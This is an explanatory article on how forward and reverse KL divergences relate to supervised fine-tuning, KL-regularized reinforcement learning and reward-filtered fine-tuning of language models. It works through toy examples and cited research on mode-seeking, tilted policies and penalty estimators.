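# Forward KL, reverse KL and f-divergences in supervised and reinforcement learning fine-tuning of language models

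## What are forward KL and reverse KL?

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Its value depends on the order of the two distributions, so there are two KL divergences between a model and its target distribution, called forward KL and reverse KL. Language model researchers care about the order because supervised fine-tuning minimizes a forward KL, while reinforcement learning with the usual KL penalty minimizes a reverse KL. Many researchers have used this difference to explain why models trained in these two ways behave differently, for instance why reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of a model's answers. Both divergences belong to a wider family called the f-divergences.

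### Language models and how developers train them

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To produce a response, a program draws one token from these probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

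π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

A language model defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution is called a policy and written π.

Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model to give high probability to each next token in an enormous body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does the same with a fixed set of example responses written by people or another model. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second model trained to predict human preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it comes from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical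 answer is right or a program passes its tests.

Left to itself, a model under RL can drift a long way from where it began. Developers often subtract a penalty for this drift, and the resulting method, KL-regularized RL, maximizes

(average reward) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, typically the model before RL, and β controls how strongly the policy is penalized for departing from it. The reference is most often the model produced by SFT, though it can be an earlier checkpoint of the RL run, according to *Regularization*, a chapter in Lambert's RLHF textbook. Many RLVR recipes now omit the penalty, according to *Lecture 10* of Lambert's 2026 RLHF course.

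### Entropy and KL divergence

The entropy of a distribution p measures how spread out it is:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A certain outcome has entropy 0, a fair coin 0.69 nats, and four equally likely responses 1.39 nats. Raising e to the entropy gives an effective number of options, which is 2 for the coin and 4 for the four responses. Nobody can sum over every response that a real model might give, so experimenters usually take the entropy of the next-token distribution and average it over many positions in a text, as Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, do. (Distillation is the training of one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Much of the evidence on KL direction comes from it, because there the target is a known distribution.)

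The KL divergence compares two distributions p and q:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

To compute KL(p‖q), we draw responses from p, take the logarithm of how many times more probable each one is under p than under q, and average the results. A KL of 0.69 nats means a typical sample from p is about twice as probable under p as under q. KL is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are identical.

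### The two directions

Let p be the target and q the model. Forward KL is KL(p ‖ q), an average over samples from the target. Reverse KL is KL(q ‖ p), an average over samples from the model.

Suppose a question has two good answers. The target gives each a probability of 0.5, but the model gives the first 0.99 and the second 0.01. Forward KL is then 1.61 nats and reverse KL is 0.64. If the model stops giving the second answer any probability, forward KL becomes infinite, because half of the target's samples are now impossible under the model. Reverse KL rises only to 0.69, because it averages over the model's outputs. These now consist only of the first answer, which the model gives twice the probability that the target does. Forward KL thus heavily penalises missing mass, meaning probability that the target has and the model lacks.

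If the target and the model trade roles, so that the target puts all its probability on one answer and the model splits its probability evenly between two, the KL values swap as well. Forward KL is 0.69 nats, because the model gives the target's only answer a probability of one half. Reverse KL is infinite, because half of the model's samples have zero probability under the target. Reverse KL heavily penalizes a model for putting probability on answers that the target makes very unlikely.

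The choice of direction depends partly on what the trainer has available. The blog post *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* (2025) points out that in pretraining, the text provides plenty of samples from the target, but the trainer cannot compute the probability of a given passage under the target. In RL, the trainer can score any response with the reward and the reference model but has no ideal responses to sample, so the samples must come from the model being trained.

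The direction of the KL divergence is tied to the source of the samples only when the divergence compares whole responses. Zucchet and Linderman stress that a trainer can also compare the two models' next-token distributions at each position of a text, in either direction and on texts from either model.

In RL, the penalty KL(π ‖ π_ref) is a reverse KL whose target is the reference model. The claim that RL minimizes a reverse KL refers instead to the whole objective, which includes the reward and has a different target.

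### A worked example

In a simple example, each response has two tokens, and each token is A or B. The target gives AA and BB a probability of 0.49 each, and AB and BA 0.01 each. AA and BB can be thought of as two good answers, and AB and BA as nearly invalid ones. The model must choose its two tokens independently, so it has only two parameters: the probability a of A in the first position and the probability b of A in the second. No values of a and b reproduce the target.

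The independent model that minimizes forward KL matches the target's frequencies at each position. A appears half the time in each position, so a = b = 0.5 and every response has probability 0.25. Half of the model's samples are then AB or BA, which together have 2% probability under the target.

For reverse KL, setting the derivatives to zero forces a and b to be equal and to satisfy

log( a / (1 − a) ) = (2a − 1) · log 49

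where 49 is the ratio of AA's probability to AB's. The equation has three solutions. One is a = 0.5, which is a saddle point and not a minimum. The others are a = 0.976 and its mirror image a = 0.024, and they are equally good. With a = 0.976 the model produces AA about 95% of the time and BB about once in 1,700 samples.

| | Target | Forward-KL optimum | Reverse-KL optimum (on A) |
|---|---|---|---|
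| AA | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.953 |
| BB | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.0006 |
| AB | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.023 |
| BA | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.023 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.79 | 1.39 | 0.23 |
| Forward KL (nats) | 0 | 0.60 | 2.96 |
| Reverse KL (nats) | 0 | 1.27 | 0.67 |

Each solution does poorly when measured by the other KL divergence. The forward-KL optimum has 0.60 nats more entropy than the target, and this excess equals the remaining forward KL. Zucchet and Linderman prove that the same equality holds on average for any model with a standard softmax output layer (the layer that turns scores into probabilities) once training has reached a local optimum of forward KL.

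Even for this restricted model, minimizing reverse KL does not always favor one of the two most probable responses over the other. For symmetric targets of this shape, it does so only when AA is more than e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as AB. With target probabilities of 0.40, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.10, the ratio is 4, and minimizing either forward or reverse KL gives every response a probability of 0.25. Zucchet and Linderman found something similar in a small simulated language model. Training on reverse KL usually left the model with less entropy than its target, but it left the model with more when the target was very diffuse or the task was too hard. In their experiments with full-size language models, they did not see average entropy rise above the target's in this way.

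### Projections and the picture of two humps

The projection of a target onto a model family is the member of that family closest to the target under a given divergence. A family is misspecified if it does not contain the target. The independent-token family is misspecified for the target above, and forward KL and reverse KL project the target onto different members of the family.

Textbooks usually illustrate the difference by fitting a single bell curve (a Gaussian) to a target distribution with two humps, or modes. The Gaussian has only one peak, so it cannot match both. Minimizing forward KL stretches it across both modes and the valley between them, where the target has little probability. Minimizing reverse KL places it over one mode and leaves the other mostly uncovered. Forward KL is therefore called mode-covering, and reverse KL is called mode-seeking.

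Frey, Patrascu and colleagues published a version of the drawing in 2000, in *Sequentially fitting "inclusive" trees for inference in noisy-OR networks*. They drew both cases to explain a problem in medical diagnosis, where the modes are rival explanations of a patient's symptoms. The standard approximations of the time minimized reverse KL and so could leave out a disease that the patient had. Frey and colleagues preferred forward KL, although it meant including some implausible diagnoses. Writers often trace the drawing to a later paper, Minka's *Divergence measures and message passing* (2005), which shows the best-fitting Gaussian changing shape as the divergence moves through a family that contains both KL directions.

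Minka gives an example similar to the token one, with two binary variables that are always equal and are both 1 with probability 3/4. Forward KL again matches each variable's frequency separately, which puts 3/8 of the probability on combinations that the target rules out. Reverse KL puts all the probability on the more likely combination, where both variables are 1. Minka does not call either answer better, because that depends on which properties of the target one wants to preserve.

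### What happens without the restriction

If the second token can depend on the first, the model can match the target distribution exactly. It picks A or B with probability 0.5 each, then repeats its choice with probability 0.98. AA and BB each get 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49, and AB and BA each get 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01. Forward and reverse KL are then both zero, their minimum, so they have the same optimum. Ordinary language models have this freedom because they condition each token on the previous ones.

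Mode-seeking and mode-covering therefore describe what happens when a model falls short of its target, either because its family can't represent the target or because training stopped early. They are not properties of the divergences alone. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) shows this by fitting two kinds of model to a target with two humps. A Gaussian spreads over both humps under forward KL and settles on one under reverse KL, but a flexible model with a separate adjustable probability for each outcome learns to match both humps under either direction.

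*Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2024) found the same for single next-token distributions, which both directions fitted almost perfectly after 200 passes of training. Forward KL fitted the target's most probable tokens first, while reverse KL started with the improbable ones. Real distillation runs stop long before the two directions converge. Wu and colleagues trained their own models for 10 or 20 passes, after which neither direction was consistently ahead. When they distilled a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 into a small one, forward KL scored higher on one test of overlap with reference answers (23.5 against 22.6) and reverse KL scored higher on another (17.9 against 16.6).

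The formulas that Wu and colleagues derive also show why unfinished training can look like mode-seeking. Under forward KL, the push on a token's score is the difference between the model's probability for that token and the target's. Under reverse KL, the push also includes the model's own probability for the token as a factor. If two tokens should each have probability 0.5 and the model gives one of them 0.001, the upward push on that token is 0.499 under forward KL and about 0.007 under reverse KL, roughly seventy times weaker. A model that gives a token far too little probability will therefore still recover it under reverse KL, but slowly.

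Forward and reverse KL are nearly equal when the model is close to the target. If the target probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5 and the model's are 0.45 and 0.55, forward KL is 0.00503 nats and reverse KL is 0.00501. Zucchet and Linderman show that, in general, the two directions also give nearly the same gradients near a perfect match, so a student that starts near its teacher and can copy it will learn in the same way under both.

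It is less clear how often real language models are flexible enough for both directions to reach the same optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues count them among the flexible families. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) objects that the shared optimum requires enough capacity and exact optimization, and that distillation into a much smaller model rarely has either. This objection somewhat weakens the demonstration by Wu and colleagues, which fits one distribution at a time with a free score for every token and so was almost certain to find the shared optimum. A real model has to produce all its next-token distributions from one set of weights. In the simulated model of Zucchet and Linderman, which includes that constraint, the two directions ended with almost identical entropy when there were few contexts to learn, but with different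 entropy when there were many. *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* informally mentions early pretraining experiments that minimized reverse KL by mistake, in which the models' outputs quickly became much more alike than those of models trained on forward KL.

RL can involve a harder kind of misspecification. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a reward that is a yes-or-no check. The ideal target is the filtered model, meaning the original model conditioned on passing the check. The model family contains the original model, where training starts, but may not contain the filtered one. To sample from the filtered model token by token, a network would have to compute at each step how likely every possible continuation is to pass, and for some checks no model of this type can do that.

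## How do supervised fine-tuning and RL each minimize a KL divergence?

In supervised fine-tuning, the target is the distribution of the demonstrator, meaning whoever or whatever wrote the example responses. In KL-regularized RL, the target is a reweighted copy of the reference model. The formulas below are for a single prompt, and training averages them over many prompts.

### Supervised fine-tuning

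Let p(y) be the probability that the demonstrator gives response y. SFT minimizes a loss called cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the demonstrator's responses under the model:

L(π) = −Σ p(y) log π(y)

Since log π(y) = log p(y) − log( p(y) / π(y) ), the loss splits in two:

L(π) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log( p(y) / π(y) )

L(π) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ π)

The demonstrator's entropy H(p) does not depend on the model, so any change to the model that lowers the loss lowers the forward KL by the same amount. A perfect model still has a loss of H(p), not zero. In practice, trainers compute the loss one token at a time. Jha, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* that this leaves the objective unchanged, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

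Supervised training uses a finite set of responses sampled from p, often one per prompt. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) therefore treats the empirical distribution of the training set as the target. With one response per prompt, that target has zero entropy, and a model that matched it exactly would have memorized the data. SFT approximates the demonstrator only if the model generalizes across prompts and training stops in time, neither of which follows from the algebra.

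### KL-regularized RL

Write r(y) for the reward. The objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Both sums are averages over the model's own samples, so they combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) [ log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − r(y)/β ]

The reward can move inside the logarithm, because r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β):

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ] )

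The expression in square brackets is positive but does not sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, Z, turns it into a probability distribution, the tilted policy π*:

Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting Z · π*(y) for the bracket gives the result:

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Z depends on the reference model, the reward and β, but not on π, so maximizing J is the same as minimizing the reverse KL to the tilted policy π*. The highest possible value of J is β log Z. Because the equation holds for every π, the best policy in a model family that does not contain π* is the reverse-KL projection of π* onto that family.

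Jha and colleagues derive the same identity, assuming a finite set of responses, a bounded reward, and a fixed reference model that gives every response nonzero probability. The tilted policy is older than RLHF. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) credits it to RL papers going back to 2010.

Nobody can compute Z for a language model because it sums over every possible response, but training does not need it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO (proximal policy optimization, the standard RL algorithm in early RLHF) as one approximate way to maximize J. DPO instead uses the formula for π* to eliminate the explicit reward.

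### An example with three responses

Suppose the reference model gives three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their rewards are 0, 1 and 1, and β = 0.5. The factor exp(r/β) is 1 for the first response and e² ≈ 7.39 for the other two. Multiplying each probability by its factor gives 0.6, 2.217 and 0.739, which sum to Z = 3.556. Dividing by Z gives a tilted policy of about (0.17, 0.62, 0.21). The value of β log Z is 0.634.

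| Policy | Probabilities | Average reward | KL to reference | J | KL to tilted policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | 0.40 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.469 |
| Second response only | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1.204 | 0.398 | 0.473 |
| Filtered model | (0, 0.75, 0.25) | 1 | 0.916 | 0.542 | 0.185 |
| Tilted policy | (0.17, 0.62, 0.21) | 0.83 | 0.394 | 0.634 | 0 |

In every row, J equals 0.634 minus half the KL to the tilted policy. A policy that always gives the second response gets the full reward, but the penalty makes it score slightly worse than the untrained reference model.

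The second and third responses have the same reward, so the second is three times as probable as the third both before and after tilting. Tilting multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(difference in reward / β), which here is at most 7.4. A good response that the reference model would produce once in a trillion samples therefore stays extremely rare. With β = 0.01, the same difference in reward would multiply the odds by e¹⁰⁰, so how far RL can move from the reference model depends heavily on β.

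### The targets differ too

Suppose a demonstrator gives the second and third responses half the time each and never gives the first. If SFT starts from the same reference model, its initial loss is 1.75 nats, the sum of the demonstrator's entropy (0.69) and the forward KL (1.06). SFT's optimum is (0, 0.5, 0.5), while RL's is still (0.17, 0.62, 0.21).

The RL optimum has an entropy of 0.92 nats, higher than the SFT optimum's 0.69 and slightly higher than the reference model's 0.90. A reader who knew only that SFT minimizes the mode-covering divergence and RL the mode-seeking one would probably have expected the SFT optimum to have the higher entropy. A flexible model can reach either target exactly, so the difference in entropy comes entirely from the targets.

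The usual summary of SFT and RL gives the direction of the KL divergence but not the target distribution. Jha and colleagues, for example, summarize SFT as "a mode-covering forward-KL objective" and RL as "a mode-seeking reverse-KL objective". Comparisons of the two methods can then attribute an effect of the target to the direction. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) studies a model with one component for an old task and one for a new task. It proves that forward KL on new data alone drives the old component's weight to zero, while reverse KL to a mixture of both tasks preserves it. But only the second target includes the old task. The paper also shows that if a fraction λ of the SFT data comes from the old task, forward KL keeps the old component's weight at exactly λ.

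Crossing the two targets with the two directions gives four methods:

| Target | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | SFT | Adversarial imitation |
| Tilted policy | Weighted or filtered SFT | KL-regularized RL |

Comparing SFT with KL-regularized RL changes both the row and the column. To isolate the direction, an experimenter has to stay within a row.

A trainer can minimize forward KL to a target built from a reference model by sampling responses from that model, weighting each by exp(r/β), and fine-tuning on the weighted responses. Filtered SFT is a cruder version that keeps only the responses that pass a check. Generative Distributional Control, which Korbak and colleagues discuss, also minimizes forward KL to such a target, and a later method, f-DPG, extends this approach to other f-divergences.

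### Adversarial imitation

For the top-right cell, the trainer needs the average of log( π(y) / p(y) ) over the model's samples, but cannot compute p(y).

Adversarial imitation estimates the missing ratio with a second network, the discriminator. Trainers show it an equal mix of demonstrations and model outputs, and train it to predict D(y), the probability that a given response is a demonstration. The best possible discriminator outputs

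D(y) = p(y) / ( p(y) + π(y) )

and from this the ratio follows:

log D(y) − log(1 − D(y)) = log( p(y) / π(y) )

If the demonstrator gives a response with probability 0.5 and the model gives it with probability 0.1, the discriminator's output D is 0.83 and the log ratio is log 5 ≈ 1.61. RL uses this log ratio as the reward. Its average over the model's samples is −KL(π ‖ p), so raising the average reward lowers the reverse KL. The ratio changes as the model changes, so training has to alternate between updating the discriminator and updating the model.

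*A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) shows that, in simulated control tasks, two existing adversarial methods minimize different divergences. AIRL minimizes reverse KL, and GAIL minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric f-divergence. Behavioural cloning, the control equivalent of SFT, minimizes forward KL.

The adversarial methods beat behavioural cloning by a wide margin when demonstrations were scarce. Ghasemipour and colleagues considered two explanations. One was that mode-seeking is better for control. The other was that the adversarial methods also match how often the demonstrator visits each state, whereas behavioural cloning matches only the demonstrator's actions in the demonstrated states. To separate the two, they changed AIRL's reward function to minimize forward KL and kept the rest of the adversarial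 setup. They concluded that matching state visits contributed most to the adversarial methods' advantage.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, 2024) applies the analysis to language models, where the state is the text so far. Matching the distribution of whole responses with forward KL gives ordinary SFT, while matching the distribution of partial responses gives SFT with more weight on early tokens, since an early mistake affects everything after it. The paper also proposes the adversarial objective for language models, but the printed formula has its sign reversed and would push the model away from the demonstrations.

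### RL as Bayesian inference

The tilted policy has the form of a Bayesian posterior, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. This interpretation comes from work on control as inference. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) reviews that work and traces it to Todorov, Ziebart, Kappen, Toussaint and others. Levine gives each step a binary variable that indicates whether the step was optimal, and sets the probability that it was to exp(reward), which requires rewards to be zero or below. Conditioning on every step being optimal multiplies the probability of each sequence of actions by the exponential of its total reward.

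The approach goes wrong when the environment involves chance. Suppose a safe action always earns −1 and a gamble earns either 0 or −100 with equal probability. The gamble's average reward is −50, but exact inference values it at log(0.5 · e⁰ + 0.5 · e⁻¹⁰⁰) ≈ −0.69, above the safe action, because conditioning on success assumes good luck. Levine avoids this by holding the environment's probabilities fixed and optimizing only the policy. Plain text generation does not have the problem, because choosing a token always appends that token, but the problem can return when a model calls a search engine or talks with a person.

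Korbak and colleagues apply the idea to language models. Dividing the RL identity by β gives J/β = log Z − KL(π ‖ π*). Statisticians call the left side the evidence lower bound, and maximizing it is variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior. This view separates choosing a target from approximating it, much like the rows and columns of the table above. A developer could sample from the same posterior without training, for example by generating from the original model and rejecting unacceptable outputs.

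Korbak and colleagues also argue that divergence minimization, rather than reward maximization, explains why RLHF works. Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-reward responses, even if the reward is perfect and the model has explored everything. Divergence minimization without RL, as in Generative Distributional Control, works about as well as KL-regularized RL. Their point about the KL penalty looks weaker now that many RLVR recipes drop it and still produce useful models.

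In an online discussion of the paper, several commenters questioned whether collapse onto the best response is a failure. They argued that if one answer is best, the model should give it every time, and that a developer who wants varied answers can reward variety directly, for instance by rewarding a solution only when earlier attempts have failed. They saw the KL penalty as a practical way to keep the model exploring and prevent it from over-optimizing the reward model. One commenter expected PPO to work without the penalty, because PPO already limits each change to the policy. The paper's defenders replied that developers never have a perfect reward, and that human text contains knowledge and values worth keeping as a prior.

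Another objection is that developers usually set β too low for the update to be Bayesian in any ordinary sense. If the reward is a log-likelihood, β = 1 is a standard Bayesian update, β = 0.5 counts the evidence twice, and β = 0.02 counts it fifty times. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on such settings. The account also does not explain why reward in RLHF experiments grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL from the starting model.

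O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) argue in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* that the usual formulation of the wider framework, RL as inference, leaves out the value of learning about the environment. An RL system does not know its environment in advance, so it has to weigh what it would learn from an action as well as the reward it would bring. Similarly, the identity for J gives the best policy when the reward of every response is known, but in training the model only learns the rewards of responses it samples.

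### Objectives that combine both directions

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, write fine-tuning as a single problem that contains both KL directions:

minimize KL(data ‖ π) + β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is a forward KL that fits the data, and the second is a reverse KL that keeps the model near the reference. RLHF does this in two stages. The first stage fits a reward model to human preferences by maximum likelihood, which minimizes a forward KL. The RL stage then looks for the policy, among those the network can represent, with the smallest reverse KL to the reference policy tilted by the learned reward.

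Swamy and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, this two-stage route produces the same policy as fitting the preference data directly by maximum likelihood. The main condition is that the reward models and the policies are equally expressive, so that each policy corresponds to exactly one reward model. The proof also assumes exact optimization and, when there is a reference model, that the policy family contains the optimum. When these conditions hold, adding a reverse-KL stage gives no advantage, so any benefit of RL in practice must arise because at least one of them fails.

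A linear version of SPIN, a method that trains a model to prefer demonstrations over its own samples, has the same average gradient as supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model's samples contribute only the average of ∇log π(y) over responses y drawn from the model π, which is always zero because probabilities sum to one. So a method can train on the model's own samples and still minimize forward KL, as SFT does.

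Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, start from a different combination:

maximize (average reward) − μ KL(demonstrations ‖ π)

Its gradient is the usual RL gradient, computed on the model's samples, plus μ times the SFT gradient, computed on demonstrations. Lv and colleagues put both into one formula with four factors:

mask × (1 / sampling weight) × advantage × ∇π(y)

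The advantage measures how good a response is, usually as its reward relative to a baseline. The mask switches off updates that might be unstable. For SFT the advantage is always 1 and the sampling weight is the model's current probability for the response. For PPO the sampling weight is the probability under the slightly older policy that generated the response. (Lv and colleagues call this weight the "reference policy", but it is not the reference model in the KL penalty.)

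They conclude that SFT and RL are not in conflict, but the formula shows only that a trainer can add the two gradients. If the demonstrations include responses that earn no reward, the two terms push the model in opposite directions, and μ determines which has the larger effect.

Their hybrid method samples eight responses to each question. For the Qwen models, it uses SFT on a demonstration if all eight are wrong and RL otherwise. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it averaged 52.7% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.5% for SFT followed by RL, 44.5% for SFT alone and 43.1% for RL alone.

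### Where the RL identity breaks down

The identity assumes that β is above zero, that training follows the gradient of J, and that the reference model stays fixed. Common RL recipes break each of these assumptions.

At β = 0 the tilted policy is undefined, because its formula divides by β, so training does not minimize a reverse KL to any tilted policy. The objective is just the average reward, and in the three-response example every policy that avoids the first response is equally good, including (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.5). As β shrinks toward zero, the tilted policy approaches the filtered model, (0, 0.75, 0.25), but at exactly zero the objective no longer favors that split. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) describes β = 0 as a common choice for tasks with verifiable answers and notes that it can lead to collapse.

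PPO and GRPO (group relative policy optimization, a variant common in RLVR) use clipping, which changes the gradient. They generate a batch of responses and make several updates on it. To keep these updates small, they stop raising the probability of a good token until the next batch once it has grown by a set proportion, often 20%. That limit is 0.12 for a token that started at 0.10. Jha and colleagues note that clipping has no effect at the policy that generated the batch. On later updates, clipping may stop the algorithm from following the gradient of J.

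The KL penalty is another source of error, because trainers have to estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares two estimators, each placed either in the reward or directly in the loss. K1 is log(π/π_ref) for each sampled token. K3 is π_ref/π − 1 − log(π_ref/π), which has the same average but less noise. Only K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient on average. K1 in the loss has an average gradient of zero, so the penalty has no systematic effect.

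GRPO puts K3 in the loss, which gives a gradient that weights each sampled token's ∇log π by π_ref/π. Averaging over samples from π cancels the π in the denominator and leaves an average over π_ref, which is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π) for the next token. The penalty therefore acts, token by token, like a forward KL, although GRPO's users describe it as a reverse KL. In Shah and colleagues' runs on mathematics problems with 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, training was stable with K3 in the loss and collapsed with K3 in the reward. The unbiased setting, K1 in the reward, gave better models both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training domain. When the samples come from an older policy, all four settings are biased.

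Some recipes also replace the reference model during training with a recent copy of the policy. If each stage runs to its optimum, the policy after k stages is proportional to π_ref exp(k r/β), where π_ref is the original reference. This is the tilted policy for a penalty of β/k. In the three-response example, a single reset moves the optimum from (0.17, 0.62, 0.21) to (0.03, 0.73, 0.24) with β unchanged. *EMA Policy Gradient* updates the reference gradually, using a moving average of the policy throughout training.

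## What does fine-tuning on reward-filtered samples optimize?

Filtered SFT lets developers train on a reward without running an RL algorithm. They sample responses from a model, keep the ones that pass a check, and fine-tune on them.

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu et al., 2022) used fine-tuning on reward-filtered samples to teach a 6-billion-parameter model to reason in steps. The model wrote out its reasoning and an answer for each training question. Zelikman and colleagues kept the reasoning that led to a right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and used the new model to generate the next training set.

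*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes et al., 2023) compares several versions of this loop. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) runs a single round. RAFT keeps the highest-scoring sample for each prompt and works through small batches. ReST trains several times on the same samples, raising the passing score each time, and starts each round from the latest model. Singh and colleagues restart from the base model in every round. This performed about as well on the trained task as starting from the latest model, and much better on other tasks.

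### The target of one round

Let v(y) be 1 if response y passes the check and 0 if it fails, and let A be the reference model's pass rate. The responses that survive the filter have the distribution

π_f(y) = π_ref(y) v(y) / A

which is the filtered model. SFT on these responses minimizes H(π_f) + KL(π_f ‖ π), so one round is a forward-KL projection of the filtered model onto the model family. In the three-response example, about 40 of every 100 samples pass, 30 of them the second response and 10 the third. The target is therefore (0, 0.75, 0.25).

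At the start of training, the forward KL is −log 0.4, or 0.916 nats. In general, KL(π_f ‖ π_ref) = −log A, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* proves that π_f is closer to the reference model than any other distribution that always passes.

If the trainer instead keeps every sample and weights it by exp(r/β), the weighted log-likelihood is

Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) log π(y) = Z Σ π*(y) log π(y)

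and maximizing it minimizes KL(π* ‖ π), the forward KL to the tilted policy. With β = 0.5, 100 samples from the reference model contain about 60 failures with weight 1 and 40 passes with weight 7.39, and fitting them gives (0.17, 0.62, 0.21). KL-regularized RL has the same optimum if the model family contains it. Singh and colleagues identify this weighting (with β = 1) as reward-weighted regression, a method from robot control.

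When rewards are graded and β is small, a few samples can determine the whole update. At β = 0.05, a response with reward 1 gets 7.4 times the weight of one with reward 0.9 and 22,000 times the weight of one with reward 0.5.

### Repeating the loop

Singh and colleagues derive the loop from expectation–maximization, a standard statistical algorithm that alternates between two steps. The first step reweights the current model's outputs by reward, and the second fits the model to the reweighted distribution by minimizing forward KL. If both steps are exact, a lower bound on the log-probability of success never decreases.

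If the filter is a fixed yes-or-no check and training fits the filtered distribution exactly, a second round changes nothing, because every sample from the model already passes. Later rounds can help only because training is incomplete, or because a model that has learned from some prompts begins to solve others. Singh and colleagues found that further rounds helped on mathematics problems, but on programming problems most of the gain came from the first round. Later rounds lowered programming performance, possibly because the model was overfitting a small set of training problems.

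The filter also passes responses that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. *RL-STaR* (2024) proves that such errors become rarer in the training data over successive rounds if the starting model is good enough. That result must depend on the paper's simplified model of reasoning, in which each step depends only on the one before, because exact filtering of whole responses leaves the relative probabilities of two passing responses unchanged, even when one contains bad reasoning.

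### Yes-or-no rewards as β shrinks

Filtered SFT and KL-regularized RL have different targets at any β above zero, but with a yes-or-no reward the targets converge. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* gives the exact gap:

KL(π_f ‖ π*) = log( 1 + ((1 − A)/A) · exp(−1/β) )

In the three-response example, this is 0.185 nats at β = 0.5 and 0.00007 nats at β = 0.1, and it goes to zero as β does.

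In the other direction, KL(π* ‖ π_f) is infinite at every β above zero, because the tilted policy gives failing responses some probability and the filtered model gives them none. The divergence is also infinite for any other policy with full support, meaning one that gives every response a nonzero probability. Language models with a softmax output layer have full support, so even a model that fails once in a billion samples is infinitely far from the filtered model in reverse KL. Reverse KL therefore cannot be used to train toward the filtered model itself, but forward KL can, as in filtered SFT.

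Despite the infinity, RL can aim at a tilted policy that is almost identical to the filtered model. A more practical problem is that the model family may contain neither the tilted policy nor the filtered model. In that case, a small β can push RL toward a few of the passing responses, as a toy experiment in the paper illustrates.

The paper also translates β into a target pass rate. Tilting multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β), so the tilted policy passes with probability

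μ = A exp(1/β) / (1 − A + A exp(1/β))

and solving for β gives

β = 1 / [ log( μ/(1 − μ) ) + log( (1 − A)/A ) ]

For a target pass rate of 90%, β should be about 0.23 if the base model passes 10% of the time and about 0.45 if it passes half the time. A base model that already passes 90% of the time needs no tilting, which corresponds to an infinite β. The paper argues that developers should choose μ and calculate β from it, because the same β produces different pass rates for different base models. They would first have to estimate A by running the check on a batch of samples.

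The formula applies to one prompt at a time, which complicates this advice because no single β gives every prompt the same target pass rate. For example, a β of 0.23 multiplies the odds of passing by about 80. This raises a base model pass rate of 50% to 99%, but raises one of 0.1% to only about 7%.

### How filtering relates to the policy gradient

The policy gradient is the gradient of the average reward, the quantity that RL without a KL penalty follows. For a yes-or-no reward it is

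Σ π(y) v(y) ∇log π(y)

Filtered SFT on samples from the reference model follows

(1/A) Σ π_ref(y) v(y) ∇log π(y)

Training starts at π = π_ref, where the two gradients differ only by the factor 1/A. If the model in the three-response example has a separate score for each response, the policy gradient at the start is (−0.24, 0.18, 0.06), and the filtered SFT gradient is (−0.60, 0.45, 0.15), which is 2.5 times as large. If the trainer pools the surviving samples from many prompts, each prompt contributes in proportion to its own pass rate, and the pooled gradient matches the policy gradient up to a single constant factor.

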